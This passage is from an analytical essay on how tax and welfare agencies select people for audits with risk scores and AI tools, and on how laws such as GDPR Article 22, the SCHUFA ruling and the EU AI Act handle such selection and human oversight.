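The IRS acknowledged the racial disparities in 2023 and then sharply cut EITC audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency, gives the number of audits started by the division responsible for most of them.

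| Audits started | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EITC | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other | 64,526 | 160,107 |
| Total | 248,133 | 246,628 |

The cut reduces the number of black claimants who are audited, but it doesn't necessarily change their risk relative to others. If the IRS had done 53% fewer EITC audits in 2014 with the same selection method, it would have audited 1.41% of black claimants and 0.49% of others. The gap would have fallen from about two percentage points to 0.9, but black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited. Whether that counts as success depends on the measure, and TIGTA found that the IRS hadn't set a measurable goal for reducing the disparity.

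In 2022 the Treasury told the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates for households earning under $400,000. TIGTA also says that the cut in EITC audits made the IRS more likely to meet this aim. But moving staff from EITC audits to other audits in the same division can't have helped much, because nearly all of the division's audits involve people below that limit and it started almost as many as before.

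The IRS also introduced a new model for scoring returns in 2024 and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing information about parents. It planned two pilots, one to test a machine-learning model against the Dependent Database and the other to select EITC returns by their business expenses, a change suggested by Elzayn and colleagues' findings. The business expenses pilot began in August 2024, but neither pilot had produced results when TIGTA reported in May 2025.

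The IRS considered the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the share of audits that changed nothing when judging its audits. *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, warned that without more performance measures the IRS might miss chances to identify the riskiest returns. The IRS has since agreed to monitor the demographics of the taxpayers it selects for audit every year.

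Quotas for the number of cases selected also contributed to the problem. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) explains that the IRS used to select a fixed number of cases even though the mix of returns changed during the tax season. Many EITC claimants file early, and they differ greatly from those who file late. With a quota of 1,000 returns a week, for example, the IRS would select 1,000 whether the week had 3,000 promising cases or only 200. It now varies the number to select the most productive cases.

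### A 6% target for food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor American households buy food. States run it, but the federal government has historically paid for all the benefits. Under a 2025 budget law, H.R. 1, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits from October 2027. Their share will range from 5% to 15%, with higher shares for higher error rates.

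The payment error rate is the sum of a state's overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits it issued. Every year state auditors re-examine a random sample of households, and the US Department of Agriculture uses their reviews to estimate each state's rate. The rate excludes small errors, which in 2024 were those of $56 or less.

The 6% target applies to a whole state's error rate and does not determine the cut-off for a household's risk score. A state with an error rate of 7% can set any cut-off, or none. But the target gives the state a strong reason to find errors before they reach the sample. A state that issues $4 billion in benefits would pay nothing at an error rate of 5.9% and $200 million at 6%.

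States can reduce their SNAP payment error rate by having experienced staff check applications before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that many states already use predictive models to choose which applications to check. The radio programme Marketplace reports that states are also spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for mistakes. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP.

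The risk model that Chohlas-Wood tested estimates the chance that a payment is wrong by more than the tolerance, so an error of $60 counts as much as one of $400. But the state's error rate under the law depends on the total dollars in error, so a state might do better by ranking households by the expected size of the error. That would probably move checks towards larger households, because they receive larger payments.

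Chohlas-Wood compared risk scores with using a language model to read the documents in each file and flag specific discrepancies. He simulated both approaches, and a combination of the two, using federal records of errors that auditors had found in 2024. He used a real risk model trained on data from the two previous years, but the language-model system was hypothetical, so he had to assume how well it would work.

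| Assumption | Check based on a risk score | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What staff examine | Whole parts of the file, such as earnings | One possible discrepancy |
| Time | 10 minutes for each part | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Can find income the household never reported | Yes | No |

He also assumed that the AI system would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right. In the combined approach, staff checked flagged cases first, starting with the highest risk scores, and then searched the unflagged ones.

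Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started with an error rate of at least 6%. Risk scores brought the rate below 6% in 25 of them, AI flags in 19, and the combination in 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. In California, AI flags quickly brought the rate below 6%, while risk scores took about ten times as much staff time to do so. In Massachusetts, AI flags never brought the rate below 6%, because too many errors left no trace in the documents.

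Most of the cost advantage of flags follows from the simulation's assumptions. A five-minute check of a flag has a 64% chance of correcting an error (80% of 80%), so each correction takes about eight minutes. If a fifth of the parts examined because of a risk score contained an error, staff would correct an error in one of every ten checks. At ten minutes each, that is 100 minutes per correction. Chohlas-Wood's simulation allows 20 minutes to check both earned and unearned income, but he cites a state where staff took under five. At that speed, a correction would take about 25 minutes, still three times as long as with a flag.

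Chohlas-Wood varied his assumptions one at a time, and the combination remained cheaper than risk scores alone in most of the places where both succeeded. That is some reassurance, but nobody has measured how accurate the flags would be in real case files. His cost estimates leave out developing the software and correcting the errors. The federal records also exclude households found ineligible, so the starting error rates are generally a few points too low and the real target would be harder to reach.

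The two methods would also lead staff to different households. The AI system would mostly find errors that the office could have avoided, such as a wage a caseworker mistyped. Risk scores can also send staff to a household that has hidden a job. Both methods can reduce a state's error rate. However, a household whose caseworker mistyped a wage may never notice the check, while one with a high risk score may have to send more documents and wait longer for food benefits.

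### Reviews of British benefits

In Britain, councils pay housing benefit, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a central risk model to choose claims for them to review. About two thirds of the claims flagged as high risk over three years were correct, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and reported by the Guardian in June 2024. This meant more than 200,000 people had gone through a review they didn't need. A council that has to review every claim on the list can't override the score, even if its staff know the claimants well.

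The DWP also reviews claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department is testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims to review. A spokesperson said the reviews had already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews identified a payment error.

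Both figures could be right. Finding a few large overpayments can financially justify many reviews that find nothing. But the savings depend on how long the errors would otherwise have lasted, which the department can estimate but can't observe. A review that stops an overpayment of £100 a month saves £600 if the claimant would have reported the change after six months, and £2,400 if the error would have continued for two years.

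The £1.7 billion is also a poor measure of the new model, because the department was already making these savings while the model was still on trial. To judge the model, the DWP would have to compare the claims the model selects with those selected in the usual way over the same period. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK, so the comparison should include results for each group.

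The DWP says its staff will always make the decisions on selected cases. As in Rotterdam, that doesn't prevent needless reviews. It also doesn't settle whether the model should predict any error or only large ones. A model that predicts the amount overpaid would probably give higher scores to claims with high payments, such as those from families with high rents, even if smaller claims contained errors just as often.

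### Errors found and errors left

Defenders of targets argue that agencies need pressure to protect public money. In SNAP, for example, a state that overpaid households used to bear little of the cost. States are now improving staff training and giving applicants clearer instructions, as well as buying software. If these changes reduce errors, both taxpayers and underpaid households will benefit. It's too early to know whether the penalties will work, since they don't begin until October 2027.

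SNAP's target also encourages prevention better than targets for errors or money found, because it measures the errors that remain in a random sample. A state benefits as much from preventing a mistake as from correcting it before payment. An agency that has to find a certain amount of money finds its target harder to meet when mistakes are prevented, as CNAF may discover when pre-filled forms leave its inspectors with fewer errors to find. Under the SNAP rules, a state also gains nothing by recording doubtful cases as errors, although its auditors now have a reason to overlook errors in the sample.

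| What the agency counts | Easiest way to improve the result | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | Check people whose errors are easy to predict | The size of errors and those the agency prevented |
| Money found | Check people who may owe large sums | Small errors and most underpayments |
| Return on spending | Send letters to people who may not reply | Whether those people were entitled to the money |
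| Errors remaining in payments | Prevent mistakes, or restrict who can claim | People wrongly refused a benefit |
| Correct decisions in finished cases | Choose simple cases | Errors in cases nobody checks |

SNAP's error rate comes closest to measuring the quality of decisions, because it includes underpayments. But it is calculated from a sample that contains only households receiving benefits. If an overcautious state wrongly refuses a family, the mistake doesn't raise the error rate.

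An agency could measure the quality of its decisions by having a second official re-examine a random sample of finished checks and refused applications without knowing the original conclusion. The sample would have to include people who lost a benefit because they didn't answer a letter. If about 10% of decisions were wrong, the agency would need roughly 400 cases to estimate the error rate to within three percentage points.

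Under a target based on this measure, a correct finding that nothing is wrong would count as much as a correctly calculated overpayment, so an inspector would no longer need to check high-scoring households to meet her target. But she could do well by choosing 200 simple cases, even if she never found an overpayment. The agency would therefore have to assign the cases itself or combine the target with a measure of the errors left in its payments, as multitask theory suggests when a single target covers only part of the job.

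## When a score counts as a decision in law

When an agency assigns cases by score, its inspectors don't choose whom to check. In the European Union, this can make the selection unlawful. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by computer without human involvement.

Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about someone. Profiling alone doesn't make Article 22 apply. An office that scores 10,000 claimants and then ignores the scores has profiled all of them but hasn't made a decision about any of them.

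A decision that meets all three conditions can still be lawful. The GDPR allows it if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A benefit office would usually need a law of this kind, because people who depend on the money can hardly refuse consent.

An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve whatever the computer suggests. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An inspector who may skip any household on her list has the authority. But she may not have time to read the files, or may be unable to skip many households and still find the 50 errors her manager expects.

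### A credit score and a refused loan

The leading case on scores began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete some of it. SCHUFA revealed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

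The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the applicant went to court. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a score could itself be a decision. The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that it could (case C-634/21).

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, so it also met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German judges' finding that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

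The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency could call its score mere preparation and avoid the duty to explain it. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly". Suppose three lenders turn down 98%, 80% and 55% of applicants with low scores. The first is in the same position as the lenders in the SCHUFA case, but the judgment doesn't settle the other two. These percentages can also overstate the score's influence. If the third lender would have turned down half of these applicants without seeing a score, the score has changed very few of its decisions.

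The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised credit scoring. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* therefore overstates the ruling by calling it a ban on all automated scoring that significantly affects people's lives.

### Is the score the decision, or the check?

Case 498440 before France's Conseil d'État depends partly on whether the SCHUFA ruling extends to a list of people to check. In July 2024 the associations asked CNAF, the family benefits fund, to stop scoring claimants. Its director didn't answer within two months, which French law treats as a refusal. The associations challenged that refusal in October. The two sides disagree about all three conditions of Article 22. This section takes CNAF's arguments from its opponents' quotations and summaries.

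| Condition | The associations | CNAF |
|---|---|---|
| A decision | Calculating the score is the decision | Only an administrative act can be a decision |
| Solely automated | A computer calculates the score | An inspector chooses whether to open a check |
| Significant effect | A high score leads to checks that can be intrusive | A check only means answering an inspector's requests |

The first row matters most because it determines what CNAF can prove from the inspector's role. If opening a check is the decision, CNAF can avoid Article 22 by showing that inspectors make a real choice. If calculating the score is the decision, a later choice doesn't make the calculation less automated, and inspectors' freedom matters only as evidence of how strongly they draw on the score.

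CNAF's claim that only an administrative act counts as a decision looks weak. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the associations' lawyer, replies that "decision" has its own meaning in EU law, independent of French administrative law. The SCHUFA ruling supports him, because it found that a private agency's credit score can be a decision, and such a score isn't an administrative act anywhere. The Court also refused to treat that score as only preparation for someone else's decision, which is close to how CNAF describes its own score.

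The associations' case is weaker on how strongly inspectors draw on the score. In his earlier brief, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argues that it's enough for the chance of a check to rise with the score, even if some high scorers aren't checked. That is a much looser test than refusal in almost all cases, which is what the German judges found. CNAF's own figures show that 63% of households in its highest band were checked within a year, well short of almost all. The ethics committee's minutes record that inspectors check nearly all of the top 1%, which is much closer to the German finding.

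A court could therefore find that the score counts as a decision for some households but not for others. That would be awkward, since a household would gain or lose the protection of Article 22 as its rank changed from month to month. But credit scores work in the same way. SCHUFA's score determined the outcome for applicants near the bottom, while those with good scores might still have been refused for another reason.

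The associations also argue that CNAF faces a dilemma. If the score has a significant effect on who is checked, Article 22 applies. If it has none, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argues, the tool doesn't achieve its purpose, so CNAF doesn't need to process the data and the processing is unlawful for a different reason.

CNAF has a defence, because a score can be useful without being decisive. Suppose a score raises a household's chance of a check from 1% to 20%. The office finds more overpayments than it would by checking at random, yet inspectors do not check four in five of these households. It would be hard to argue that they draw on the score as a lender draws on a credit rating. The argument that the score counts as a decision is harder for CNAF to answer at the top of the list, where the score is most useful because inspectors follow it.

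The SCHUFA case also involved two organisations, one that calculated the score and another that acted on it. CNAF and its 101 local offices divide the work in a similar way, so a claimant who asks a local inspector why her household was on the list may not get a full answer. More of that answer has been public since CNAF published the code of its current model on 15 January 2026. CNAF had refused to release the previous model's code, which La Quadrature du Net requested again that month.

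### Whether a check is significant

According to the associations, CNAF says that opening a check "simply exposes" a claimant to having to answer an inspector's requests. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, rejected this in its observations of 3 October 2025 to the court. In a passage quoted by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the ombudsman writes that a check worries people, intrudes on their private lives and can stigmatise them by placing them under suspicion. The ombudsman accepts that the rules allow checks on every claimant, but does not accept that a check therefore has no significant effect.

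This is convincing for home visits, where the inspector can ask to see papers and question neighbours, but less so for a letter that asks for one payslip. CNAF's score leads to both kinds of check and doesn't determine which one follows, so a court would need to know how often a high score leads to a visit. What happens to the money during the check also matters. When the IRS holds back an American family's tax refund during an audit, the effect looks much more like a refused loan.

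The associations don't separate these effects clearly. They count the suspicion that a listed household faces as part of the score's effect, and cite Dubois's study for CNAF. The study supports the claim that being on the list has consequences, but provides little evidence on whether the score decided who was then checked.

### A claim that doesn't depend on who decides

The associations also accuse CNAF of discrimination, a claim that does not depend on whether an inspector approves each check. French law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, disability and particular economic vulnerability. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

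People who allege discrimination must first present facts that suggest it. The other side must then prove that it had objective reasons unrelated to discrimination. Génération-NT quotes the ombudsman's opinion that a "presumption of indirect discrimination seems established", because the tool appears to lead to too many checks on the poorest claimants. The ombudsman also concluded that CNAF hadn't provided enough information to show that these extra checks were necessary and appropriate. CNAF could still answer that conclusion with better evidence.

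CNAF objects that the burden of proof shifts only when there are identified victims. Against this, the associations cite several Court of Justice rulings, including *Feryn* (2008), about a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that it wouldn't hire immigrants to fit doors. No rejected applicant had brought the case, but the Court still expected the company to prove that it didn't discriminate.

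CNAF acknowledges that its selection by design concerns poorer households more than better-off ones, though it targets those with no income less. It adds that choosing households at random, or by the largest amounts, would put a different pressure on certain groups. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* reports that CNAF attributes the effect of the minimum income and in-work benefits to quarterly income declarations, which give claimants more opportunities to make mistakes. CNAF says that without these variables the model would miss the situations where errors are most common.

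A higher error rate is a relevant reason for more checks. But CNAF would also have to show that it couldn't recover a similar amount with less burden on the same people, for example by correcting errors in the declarations before it pays. The results of its yearly random draw, broken down by group, could provide some of the evidence.

The associations also claim direct discrimination, because some protected characteristics raise a household's score. CNAF replies that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that this doesn't justify using it to choose whom to check. The objection is sound, because a fund can need to know that a claimant has children to calculate her benefits without needing to suspect her more because of them. It doesn't settle whether each disputed variable stands for a protected characteristic.

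CNAF changed its model in the middle of the case, so the associations made a fallback request. They want the court to end the scoring because of the model in use since January 2026, even if it finds that the refusal of September 2024 was lawful. A Conseil d'État ruling of 2021 allows judges to consider such changes up to the day they decide, so a new model doesn't make the case pointless.

La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) calls on the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU. According to SAF, written submissions were due to end in late January 2026, and the claimants expected a public hearing that spring.

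### Dutch advice on selecting people for checks

The Dutch data protection authority addressed the same problem in its October 2024 advice on Article 22 and automated selection tools. It said that selecting someone for a check can itself be an automated decision, even if an official examines the case afterwards. This view is closer to the associations' position than to CNAF's, because it treats the choice of whom to check separately from the conclusion of the check.

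This approach gives different results for the Dutch systems. In Rotterdam, the consultants' judgment came too late to make the model's selection a human one. Article 22 would be harder to apply at DUO, the student grants agency, where staff chose not to check most of the high-risk students. But human involvement can take a selection outside Article 22 without making it fairer, and DUO's students would then have to rely on discrimination law.

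### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems as well as the decisions. AI systems count as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 14 explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties now start in December 2027.

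An agency could argue that a model for choosing whom to check falls outside this category because officials assess entitlement later. The Act's exemption for systems that carry out only preparatory tasks wouldn't help, because it excludes systems that profile people, as a risk score does. The agency would have to show that selecting cases isn't part of assessing or reclaiming benefits. This would be difficult for CNAF, because its score exists to find overpayments that the fund then reclaims. It is also debatable whether a method as simple as CNAF's logistic regression meets the Act's definition of AI.

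Choosing taxpayers for an audit isn't on the list of high-risk uses. A tax authority could therefore score firms without the duties that apply to those uses, while a benefit office using the same method would have to comply with them. Whether a use is high-risk depends more on the type of payment than on the type of agency. For example, the Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits, and a model it used to reclaim them could be high-risk.

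Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. An agency could train its inspectors, explain the score and give them a button for skipping a household, then set a target that discourages them from using it. In some experiments, warnings barely changed people's behaviour, which suggests that awareness of automation bias may not achieve much either.

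Other parts of the Act could be more useful to someone who wants to know why she was checked. She can ask for an explanation of the system's role if a high-risk system contributed to a decision that significantly affects her. Agencies must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for a legal dispute, since in the French case the two sides were still exchanging written arguments 15 months after the claim.

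### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to rewrite Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that specify whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

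This wording makes it harder to rely on a signature, but the Act also allows more automation. An organisation can generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, a score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, whereas in Britain the organisation usually has to provide these safeguards.

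The housing benefit reviews show how little this may help with selection. A council that must review every claim on the central list has no meaningful involvement in choosing those claims. A claimant would still have to show that starting a review is a significant decision. If she succeeded and asked for human intervention, the council could reply that an official was already reviewing her claim. The intervention would help only if it came before she had to collect bank statements for the review.

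British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, because the Court of Justice gave it after Britain left the EU, but they may take it into account. If a court doesn't follow it, an agency can more easily argue that the score is only preparation for a decision that somebody else makes.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people can't do reliably. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can adopt a bad model, assure the public that a person decides, and leave that person to take the blame when something goes wrong.

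Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to give evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and reject the plan. Under this approach, Rotterdam would have had to show that its consultants could prevent needless invitations, which it couldn't have done.

But some mistakes can only be caught by someone who looks at the individual case. A committee approving Allegheny County's tool in advance couldn't have foreseen the wrong scores that call workers often disregarded, and nobody was in place to stop the false accusations generated by Michigan's unemployment system. Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly doesn't show that no oversight would be better.

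This reply does not answer his second objection. A person can correct some of a bad system's mistakes and still make the system look more acceptable than it is. Amsterdam's Smart Check suggests that his remedy can work, since testing led the city to abandon the model. But the city had begun the pilot despite the objections of its Participation Council. Public review without the power to reject a plan could make a flawed tool look acceptable, just as a powerless inspector can.

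The comparison should include selection without a score. Amsterdam's caseworkers also had biases, and DUO's staff increased a disparity. If agencies had to prove that an algorithm was fair but could return to human selection without proof, they might swap a system with known faults for one whose faults nobody had measured.

### What a court could ask to see

In a French discrimination case, the judge can order any investigation that seems useful. A judge deciding whether Article 22 applies needs the kind of facts such an investigation can produce, because a general statement that inspectors are free to choose doesn't show what they do in practice.

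Amsterdam's court of appeal looked for such evidence in 2023, when drivers sued Uber for closing their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court wasn't satisfied that the reviews were much more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't explained what qualifications the employees had. A benefit office with trained inspectors and a legal duty to hear claimants could make a stronger argument, but it would need records of how inspectors choose cases as well as how they finish them.

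| What the court needs to know | Useful records | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone consider the household before opening a check? | Times at which the inspector opened the file and started the check | Whether she could have read it |
| Did she use anything besides the score? | Reasons she noted at the time for checking or skipping | Whether facts in the file changed her choice |
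| Was she free to skip it? | Instructions, targets and appraisals | What a skipped case would cost her |
| How strongly did the office draw on the score? | Checks by rank, office and type of check | Whether the order of the list settled who was checked |
| Did the check have a significant effect? | Visits, suspended payments and time to completion | What the claimant went through |

Suppose an inspector's log shows that she opened 100 files from the list and started checks on 96. If she spent an average of 20 seconds on each file first, she can't have weighed much evidence. If she spent ten minutes, she may have agreed with the list after reading carefully, or she could have been planning her route. Her reasons for skipping the other four files would help show which. A note that a letter already explained the odd income figure is better evidence of judgment than a note that the household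 lived too far away.

Reasons written after a lawsuit begins are weaker evidence, because an inspector who started at the top of the list can usually find something in the file to justify her choice. The court should also ask for inspectors' reasons for checking cases as well as for skipping them. Otherwise an agency could present a few well-documented overrides as typical of the whole office.

Inspectors' targets deserve as much attention as training certificates. A judge who saw only an inspector's written permission to ignore the score would conclude that a person decides. If the judge also saw the inspector's target and the hit rates for listed and unlisted cases, the judge could work out how many choices the inspector was really free to make.

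The model's source code shows why a household scored 0.93, which matters for discrimination, but not what the inspector did with the list. The training data, which La Quadrature du Net also wants, would help to explain the model's weights, but even if CNAF published both, people couldn't tell from them whether its inspectors make a real choice.

If an agency argues that a person chose whom to check, but never recorded how long inspectors spent on a file or why they skipped one, the lack of records should count against the agency. The GDPR makes the data controller responsible for showing that it complies, and a claimant has no way of seeing an inspector's screen. Otherwise, an agency could strengthen its legal position by keeping fewer records of how its inspectors chose.
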